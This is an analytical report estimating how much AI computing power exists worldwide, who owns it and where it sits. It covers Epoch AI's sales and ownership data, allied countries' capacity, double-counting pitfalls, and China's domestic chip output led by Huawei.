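Epoch AI calculates its ranges with Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a plausible value for each uncertain input, such as the average price of a chip or Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, and calculates how many chips each company would own. After thousands of draws, Epoch AI reports the median as its main estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the range. In the sales data, most ranges run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median.

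Two companies' ranges can overlap without putting their order in doubt. If Nvidia sold more chips than the median estimate, Microsoft and Meta would both own more than their headline figures, and Microsoft would still be ahead. A higher Nvidia total would also raise both the hyperscalers' holdings and the world total, so the American share would change less than either.

A simulation can't correct for a mistake in the model, though, and some of the mistakes have been large. The Trainium2 estimate had no range, and the correction was bigger than a typical range would have allowed. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. The double count probably also explains why Epoch AI first announced the hyperscalers' share as about two-thirds, since 14.2 million is 68 percent of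 21 million and 71 percent of 20 million.

### The world total since January 2026

The Decoder's figure of "over 15 million H100e", reported on January 8, 2026, was already out of date. Three months later, Epoch's ownership data implied about 20 million for the end of December 2025. Revisions explain little of the increase, because the additional TPU computing power and the missing Trainium2 chips nearly cancel out. More likely, the January figure left out much of the last quarter of 2025, since a revenue table in Epoch AI's method stops at Nvidia's results for October.

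Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research, dates the latest update of the sales database to November 24, 2026. The analyses from that autumn give growth rates for projecting the 20 million H100e total beyond 2025. The stock tripled to 20 million during 2025, so it grew by 13.3 million that year. If quarterly additions kept growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate that You found, the world added about 5.7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2026, 7.2 million in the second and 9.0 million in the third.

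| Date | World stock (million H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published January 8, 2026 | over 15 | First release of the sales database |
| End of December 2025 | about 20 | Ownership data, as corrected in April 2026 |
| End of June 2026 | about 33 | Projection from sales growth |
| End of September 2026 | about 42 | Projection from sales growth |

The 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity that Li reported gives almost the same result, 41 million at the end of September. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but doesn't confirm the data. If that growth continued, the total would be close to 50 million in early December.

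TPU sales fit the projection. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That would be 22 percent of the projected additions, close to the TPU share of the stock at the end of 2025, which was about a fifth. The quarter's shipments were also half as large as Google's entire TPU holding nine months earlier.

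The projection for the end of June is safer than the higher total implied by an August news report. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch count of more than 60 large sites with about 12 million H100e, equal to roughly 27 percent of the computing power deployed worldwide. Dividing 12 million by 27 percent gives a world total of 44 million H100e for July, a third above the projection. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so it shouldn't be divided by a share of chips already in place.

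Growth could speed up again. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, and Epoch AI suggests that any recent slowing may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Who is in "Other"

About 3.4 million H100e, or 17 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, belong to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and the official Chinese customers. Neoclouds, of which there are dozens, probably own the largest part of this remainder, according to Epoch AI. Lambda is American, Nebius is Dutch and Nscale is British. The other owners include research laboratories and companies that buy their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

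Nvidia's figures for "sovereign AI" are evidence against adding the whole category to the American side, even though it excludes China's official purchases. Nvidia uses this term for projects that foreign governments promote to build up their own countries' computing power, and it attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue to them. Private companies own most of these projects. If the projects' share of computing power matched their share of revenue, they received about 1.2 million H100e in 2025, or 6 percent of the world's stock.

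Nvidia says these customers are mainly based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. All but Singapore are on the list of American allies used here. Without a figure for each country, an analyst can't tell how much of the 6 percent belongs to customers in allied countries. It is clearer that most of it isn't American, which limits how far the American share can rise. Taking the sovereign projects and a middle estimate of smuggled chips out of "Other" leaves about 8 percent of the world total. American companies therefore owned between 78 and roughly 86 percent.

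### Chips credited to the wrong owner

Epoch AI informally defines a chip's owner as the company that controls it, even when other investors hold a stake. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, but the dataset credits all of it to xAI. Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar ownership structure. Lenders may also have a claim on chips that a company has pledged as collateral. These arrangements don't change the national totals much while American companies run the sites, but they would matter if foreign investors gained a say in who could use them.

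The count assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power therefore appears under their main cloud suppliers, which doesn't affect the national totals because all of these companies are American. The method matters more for Oracle's 0.9 million H100e, because Oracle's customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Ownership of TPUs has also become harder to assign. Google owned essentially all of them through 2025, but Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom for itself. Broadcom plans to deliver a gigawatt of them in 2026, which is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their power needs. Assigning all the 2026 TPUs to Google would overstate Google's holdings but not the American total, because Anthropic is also an American company.

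Server assemblers could cause a larger error. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from these customers was for final buyers in the United States and Europe. Counting chips by their first buyer would therefore attribute many American-owned chips to allies. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements about its largest customers refer to final buyers. This is reasonable because hyperscalers buy so much through assemblers that their direct purchases could hardly reach half of Nvidia's revenue.

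Smuggled chips are the most serious problem for a comparison with China, because the smugglers' purchases look like sales to someone else. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The ownership charts show them as a separate Chinese category only if the reader turns on that option. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, since most seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Under that assumption, they fall in "Other", where they would make up about a fifth of the computing power at the median and nearly half at the top of the range.

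## Count the chips standing in allied countries

At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 3.6 million H100e, was outside both the United States and China. American companies probably owned between a third and three-quarters of it. Figures for individual allies are much less reliable than this total because most refer to plans, not working chips. Adding allies' capacity to American companies' fleets can also count the same chips twice.

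### Working chips and announced plans

Epoch AI estimated the American and Chinese shares from customs records. The 18 percent is what remains, so it includes India, Brazil and other countries that are not on the list of allies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90 percent in the United States and China, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. The 18 percent figure is better because CNAS took its figure from a June 2025 survey of known GPU clusters, which probably misses many small installations that appear in customs records.

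The published figures for individual hosts are patchy. A dash in the table means that the sources used for it give no figure.

| Host | Working | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK and Norway | about 2 GW by the end of 2026 | — | enough to reach almost 21 GW by 2031 |
| EU alone | under 5% of the world total in 2025 | no AI gigafactory as of June 2026 | gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal |
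| UK | — | — | at least one site above 500 MW |
| Japan | — | — | sites of several hundred MW |
| South Korea | no major cluster publicly known | — | 4 GW |
| Canada | — | — | 3.6 GW |
| Australia | no major cluster publicly known | — | a gigawatt-scale project |
| United Arab Emirates | over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in one state-backed cloud | — | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | — | — | 3.5 GW |
| Malaysia | — | about 3 GW of data centers as of January 2025 | sites of several hundred MW |

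Most of the power figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The statements about missing clusters and the EU's share come from *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment.

The construction column is nearly empty because few sources distinguish sites under construction from those that have only been announced. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does, sorting Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced, but it groups them by owner or operator, not by country.

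Adding announced projects to working capacity would badly distort a count. The announced projects in South Korea, Canada, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia total 16.1 gigawatts, eight times Europe's expected working capacity at the end of 2026. Few of them could add chips soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. A project approved in December 2026 would typically start operating between late 2028 and late 2029, and some announced projects never will.

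Total data center capacity isn't a good substitute for a count of AI chips either. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026 and China to have over 24. They put Asia-Pacific excluding China at about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14, and Latin America at about 2. Countries other than the United States and China would have 28 percent of the capacity, compared with 18 percent of the AI computing power. Many of those data centers run websites, payrolls and other ordinary software.

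### Europe

Europe's 2 gigawatts of AI data centers could run from 1.4 million to almost 2.5 million H100e, depending on the chips. The low figure assumes 1,472 watts per H100, as CoreWeave's disclosures imply. Newer chips do more with the same power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200 chips, or 250,000 H100e, on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025, and the high figure applies that ratio to Europe. With a world total close to 50 million H100e in early December 2026, Europe has about 3 to 5 percent.

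Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI data center capacity, but its own figure of 2 gigawatts implies a smaller share. It puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. That would make 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, of which 2 gigawatts is only 3 percent. Either Europe's share has fallen or the list of sites is incomplete. The list leaves out general-purpose cloud data centers, which Europe 2031 expects to hold little AI capacity. But American cloud companies could have added AI chips to those buildings without announcing an AI data center, so the omission may be larger than Europe 2031 assumes.

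Europe has few very large sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Most of the European capacity is now in the Nordic countries. If the announced projects go ahead, France will have 37 percent of Europe's capacity by 2031, and Norway and Germany will have 9 percent each.

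### South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia

A country with no publicly known major cluster may still have AI chips. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained a large language model on as many as 1,536 H200s that it had bought, according to CNAS. That is 1,536 H100e, too few to appear on a list of the world's large sites but enough to train a model with 519 billion parameters. The list of large data centers that Liang reported accounts for only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, even including sites under construction. Most chips are therefore at sites the list doesn't name, so a country with many medium-sized installations can appear to have less computing power than it does.

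South Korea and Canada have announced the largest plans in this group. South Korea has two projects, of 3 and 1 gigawatts, and Canada has two, of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts. Japan ranks with the Emirates in disclosed government spending on AI, but such totals are a poor guide to how many chips are running because, as CNAS warns, they combine early roadmaps with money already spent.

### The Gulf states

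The Emirates' plans are large enough to change the allied total, if the Emirates count as allied. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a May 2025 agreement for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners planned their Stargate UAE data center. The United States would also let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all were B300s, each year's imports would add 1.1 million H100e, more than the whole EU had at the end of 2025.

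That figure is for planned imports, so it doesn't count as installed stock. Saudi Arabia's 3.5 gigawatts, spread over three projects, has also only been announced. The kingdom has a state-owned AI company, Humain, and the Saudi agreement with Washington included over $80 billion of investments between the two countries' companies. War in the Middle East could delay construction there, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of 22 months for the Emirates doesn't allow for that.

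### Malaysia

Malaysia is the most contested host because it imports many GPUs and some of them leave the country. In January 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, tracked about 3 gigawatts of data centers under construction there and argued that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, which Notebookcheck put at 32 percent more than in all of 2024. Imports over those sixteen months total about $11.3 billion.

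China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports would therefore count up to $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when China recorded receiving them. Chinese companies also rent some of the chips that stay in Malaysia, as they do in Japan. For both reasons, it would be wrong to count all of Malaysia's imports as computing power on the American side.

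### How much of it American companies own

The chips in allied countries belong to American cloud companies, local commercial clouds, and governments or the companies they back. None of the sources divides the 18 percent among these owners, but subtraction gives a rough range for the American share. American companies owned between 78 and 86 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while 72 percent of it was in the United States. At least 6 to 14 percent of the world's total must therefore have been American-owned but located abroad, which is 33 to 78 percent of everything outside the United States and China. Any foreign-owned chips in the United States would raise the American share abroad. The range is wide because an error of two or three points in either input greatly changes such a small difference. The inputs also come from different datasets and cover slightly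 different periods.

A very different method gives a figure in the middle of that range. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiled 775 data center projects outside the United States from news reports, government announcements and industry sources. The researchers searched country by country until the third quarter of 2024, recorded who operated each project, and used investment as a stand-in for computing power because few projects disclose their chips.

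| Operator's nationality | Share of all projects by value | Share of AI projects by value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Same as the host country | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

If all the unidentified operators of AI projects were American, the American share would rise from 56 to 81 percent. The $360 billion in the dataset covers both planned and existing projects, including some in China, where public information is scarce. The result is therefore stronger evidence that American operators are the largest group abroad than it is for any exact share.

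American cloud companies still keep most of their chips in the United States. Patel and colleagues expected all the major American hyperscalers to have well over half of their computing power there for several years, and more than three-quarters in the United States and 18 close allies combined.

### The Oxford census of cloud regions

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions that national totals often combine: how much AI computing power is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies design the chips. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

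The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centers, and checked the providers' websites to see which chips customers could rent in each. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 with chips suitable for training models and nine with only chips for running them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the breakdown by provider.

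| Regions with AI accelerators | United States | China | EU (by territory) or Europe (by provider) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 26 | 22 | 27 | 57 |
| By provider | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |

American companies ran 87 regions, at most 26 of which were in the United States. They therefore ran at least 61 of the 106 regions in other countries, or 58 percent. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies ran at least 17 regions outside China, so a count by territory can include a Chinese company's chips in an ally's total.

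The last column shows zero because the sample included no providers from Japan, South Korea, Canada or the Gulf. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that small local clouds outside their census may add meaningful domestic capacity. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had both AI data centers and domestic companies operating them. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China had accelerators designed by domestic suppliers.

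The census can't be converted into H100e. The OECD developed the method with Oxford researchers, and *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD paper, says it establishes which types of chip a region offers but not how many. A region with eight H100s counts the same as one with 80,000. The OECD has since moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone, and checks the providers' software interfaces automatically. But it classifies each zone by its best chip, so the number of chips is still missing.

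### State-backed machines

CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, and 59 percent of them involve infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment.

Estimating computing power from budgets can make these projects look much larger than they are. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At $49,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost about $200 million, less than 6 percent of the budget. The rest presumably pays for buildings, software and years of service. Dividing the whole budget by the price of a chip would give about 72,000 chips, roughly 18 times the disclosed number.

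The EU has two programs, AI factories and the much larger AI gigafactories. The factories combine public supercomputers with support for companies and researchers. One planned in Galicia, Spain, has a budget of $97.1 million, enough for 2,000 to 2,600 B300s if all of it were spent on chips. The European Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories by June 2025, but a year later it had not begun building any, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

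Public and private machines can be hard to separate, as in South Korea's program. SK Telecom trained its model within a government-funded project but bought the 1,536 H200 chips itself. An analyst could reasonably list them as either commercial or state-backed, but not both.

### Who can command a chip abroad

The host state has the most direct power over a chip because it controls the site. The owner's home state can also exert power over it through the company. Richardson and colleagues call the legal basis for this the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Tech Policy Press gives the example of the CLOUD Act, an American law that compels American providers to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. The customer decides what the chip computes, within the limits of the contract.

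Washington also has power through export licenses, because nearly every ally depends on chips from American designers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped ordinary imports at 49,901 H100e per country through 2027 for most of the world, with separate quotas for approved companies. Four months later, the agreement with the Emirates envisaged 500,000 chips a year. The rule never took effect, but the two policies show how much an American decision can change the number of chips in another country. Licensing gives Washington less control over chips that have already arrived, although their owners will eventually need replacements.

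The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud involves all four kinds of power. The chips are in the Emirates, and an Emirati government department sponsors the project to run public services. Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud on infrastructure from the Emirati company G42. The department can choose what the chips are used for and the Emirati state can shut the building, but Oracle has to obey American law, and Nvidia needs an American license to send more chips. Project partners emphasize that sensitive government data will stay in the emirate, but the data's location doesn't determine who can interrupt the service. Stanford HAI similarly found that the "sovereign" products American technology companies sell often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

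### The EU with and without American chips

The EU had under 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100e in 2025, or less than 1 million by location. In the Oxford census, European providers ran at most six of the EU's 27 AI cloud regions. If those regions were equal in size and represented all EU capacity, Europeans would own at most 22 percent of the total, or 220,000 H100e. The estimate is higher using Richardson and colleagues' worldwide figures, in which American operators account for 56 percent of AI project value. Removing that share from the EU's total would leave up to 440,000 H100e.

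Leaving out American-owned chips therefore lowers the EU's total from 1 million H100e to between 220,000 and 440,000. Both estimates are rough because the census omits public supercomputers and private clusters, and Richardson and colleagues' share may not hold for Europe. But the combined total for the United States and the EU doesn't change, as long as the chips subtracted from the EU's total are added to the American one.

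### Counting the same chips twice

Adding American companies' worldwide fleets from one dataset to allied countries' capacity from another counts some chips twice. The American companies' total, at least 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, already includes the chips in their data centers in Ireland, Japan and everywhere else.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every country except China is on the American side.

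| Method | American part (million H100e) | Allied part (million H100e) | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 14.4 in the United States | 3.6 in other countries | 18.0 |
| By owner | 15.6 American-owned worldwide | 2.4 owned by others | 18.0 |
| Mixed, with double counting | 15.6 American-owned worldwide | 3.6 in other countries | 19.2 |

The mixed method counts 1.2 million H100e twice. With the 2 million located in China, the method's world total is 21.2 million, but only 20 million exist. The double counting inflates the ratio of U.S. and allied computing power to China's from 9:1 to 9.6:1. If American companies owned 86 percent of the world's computing power instead of 78, the method would count 2.8 million H100e twice and inflate the ratio to 10.4:1.

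A similar error can happen within one country when a cloud company and its customer both report the same machines. Air Street Press avoids this by leaving out tenants whose cluster operator it has already counted. Without such a rule, the 4,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could be counted under both Oracle and the Emirati government, for a total of 8,000.

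## Count the chips China makes for itself

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had supplied about 900,000 H100e of AI computing power, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. The total will probably reach 2 million H100e by the end of 2026. Much of this supply used processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so the figures overstate what China could have made alone. Memory now limits production more than processors do. Huawei's output in 2026 is roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

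### From wafer to finished chip

Analysts estimate Chinese output by working out how many chips each stage of production could support and taking the lowest figure. The stages are logic wafers, working processors, memory, packaging and delivery.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the logic wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and forecasts 60,000 in 2026. Phone processors compete with Huawei's Ascend AI chips for that capacity.

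A wafer holds many dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor, assuming that 70 percent of the dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The table applies the same defect rate to the two main Ascend designs, each of which uses two dies, on a standard 300-millimeter wafer.

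| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | 5.6 | 12.6 |

SMIC's real yields could be quite different, but the comparison helps explain why Huawei's flagship for 2026, the 950, is weaker than the older 910C. The 950 does about 0.5 H100e of arithmetic, while the 910C does 0.8. McGuire reads the decline as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working chips. Both can be true, since a wafer of the weaker chips provides more than twice as much computing power.

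A 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the form of eight stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. The following calculation combines that forecast with their highest estimate of the wafers Ascend production would need and with Epoch AI's assumption about packaging losses.

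| Stage | Assumption for 2026 | Ascend 910Cs it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 20,000 wafers a month, 7 chips per wafer | 1.7 million |
| Chinese-made HBM | 2 million stacks, 8 per chip | 250,000 |
| Packaging | 80% of assembled chips work | 200,000 |

Memory limits how many chips China can make, by a wide margin. At 20,000 wafers a month, processors would become the tighter constraint only if fewer than about 1 in 40 dies worked. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is the main constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print the circuits on processors.

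Other analysts give processors more weight. I-Connect007 reports that the market researcher TrendForce names limited wafer capacity and HBM supply as obstacles for Chinese designers, and DIGITIMES (2026) lists low yields alongside unreliable memory supply. The analysts disagree partly about how many wafers SMIC will give to AI chips. Patel and colleagues also overstate processor supply in one passage, where they write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month. They presumably meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects.

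### The tally by maker

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) adds up the chips each Chinese designer has supplied. It takes the Huawei figures from Epoch AI and estimates the rest largely from company reports.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
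| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| **Total** | **about 2.4 million** | **about 904,000** |

Huawei made about half of the chips, but they provide 78 percent of the computing power. Chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, average 0.15 H100e, about the same as Nvidia's H20, so ranking companies by number of chips would make Alibaba look much closer to Huawei than it is in computing power.

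ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting the chips to H100e, especially Huawei's. The range doesn't allow for chips that perform below their specifications, as the 910C seems to. The figures for three smaller makers, Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame, stop around June 2025. The count also leaves out Tsingmicro, Sunrise and other small companies whose chips have no public specifications.

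Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Their total of 1.31 million is close to ChinaTalk's 1.25 million.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Foreign factories made many of the parts in these chips, which ChinaTalk calls homegrown. TSMC produced more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo.

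Those dies could have supplied every Huawei chip in the tally. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so 600,000 of the first and 650,000 of the second contain 1.9 million dies. If 20 percent of assembled chips failed, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the dies for nearly all of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC made some of the dies, and expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026.

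Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from Samsung. The United States announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in all. Shipments from other suppliers raised China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.1 million stacks in total. If only 80 percent of the chips it assembled worked, it would have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs at the same yield.

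Smuggled memory adds to this supply, but the evidence for the amount is weak. Epoch AI took two distributors of Samsung memory accused of smuggling, treated their unusually high revenue as smuggled HBM and converted it at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed by September 2025, although they didn't rule out others.

A count of chips in China should include all the chips Huawei assembled from foreign parts, because laboratories can use them. But an analyst who projects the same output forward assumes that China will keep getting parts it can't easily replace.

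### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is suited to processing prompts, while the 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is better at generating answers.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
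| 950PR | Probably CXMT, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The figure in the largest row is the least tested. Epoch AI took the 750,000 from a press report of Huawei's shipment plans, then checked that CXMT could supply enough memory. The *Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this adds less support than it appears to, because both reports may reflect the same company targets.

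Huawei's revenue provides another check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise 60 percent, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips nearly doubles, but their computing power rises only 56 percent, from about 565,000 to 880,000 H100e, because so many of the new chips are 950s. The expected revenue growth is much closer to the growth in computing power than to the growth in the number of chips.

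Other Chinese designers are growing too. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at 80 percent, which would mean another 220,000 H100e from the rest in 2026. Adding this and Huawei's 2026 production to ChinaTalk's 904,000 gives about 2 million H100e by the end of December. This total is rough, and the estimate for Huawei's rivals is the less certain part. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Cambricon to join Huawei in dominating China's AI server market, so Huawei's share may already be lower than 80 percent.

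### Huawei compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e, or 26 times the 880,000 H100e it expects from Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, round the ratio to 25 and explain that Nvidia makes four times as many chips, each of which does about seven times as much arithmetic as a Huawei chip. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, its output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

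The same study supports much larger ratios if the analyst excludes some chips based on their memory. Excluding chips with foreign memory cuts Huawei's output to 500,000 H100e and raises the ratio to 46 to 1. Also excluding the 950PR, which leaves only chips with Chinese-made HBM, raises it to 190 to 1. The lowest ratio is the right one for counting the chips China gains in 2026. The 46-to-1 ratio better reflects what Huawei could make without foreign memory.

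Nvidia's total is also uncertain. It averages 3.9 H100e per chip, compared with 2.27 for a B300. Some of the difference comes from Rubin chips, but Nvidia had recorded no sales of them by the end of July. If it sold only B300s this year, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Epoch AI also describes its conversion as TPP in one place and as 8-bit speed in another. If it used TPP based on 4-bit arithmetic, the ratio with only B300s would be 23 to 1.

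Sales data suggest that Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's. If growth continued at its recent pace, the world would add about 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia's usual 60 percent share would be 20 million, or 23 times Huawei's output.

A comparison of two companies also leaves out chips from Google and Amazon in the United States and from Cambricon and Alibaba in China. Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100e of those 33 million, so foreign designers would outproduce them by about 30 to 1. The ratio of computing power in use is lower because China also has imported chips.

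### What market share measures

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales. Huawei based this on its own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is plausible because $12 billion a year is $3 billion a quarter, more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the three months to October 25.

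Analysts also see Chinese makers gaining share in their home market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that they now hold more than half of it. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years.

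None of these shares measures how much computing power China produces. Huawei's share of the Chinese market rises when Washington or Beijing blocks Nvidia's sales, even if Huawei makes no more chips. DIGITIMES projected that Chinese vendors would have about 13 percent of the world market, but Huawei's chips average 0.6 H100e and Nvidia's 3.9, so a share of units or sales can be several times larger than the share of computing power.

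### The case for faster growth

Western estimates of Huawei's output have repeatedly been too low.

| Estimate | Year of output | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, using Chinese-made HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 |
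| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million |

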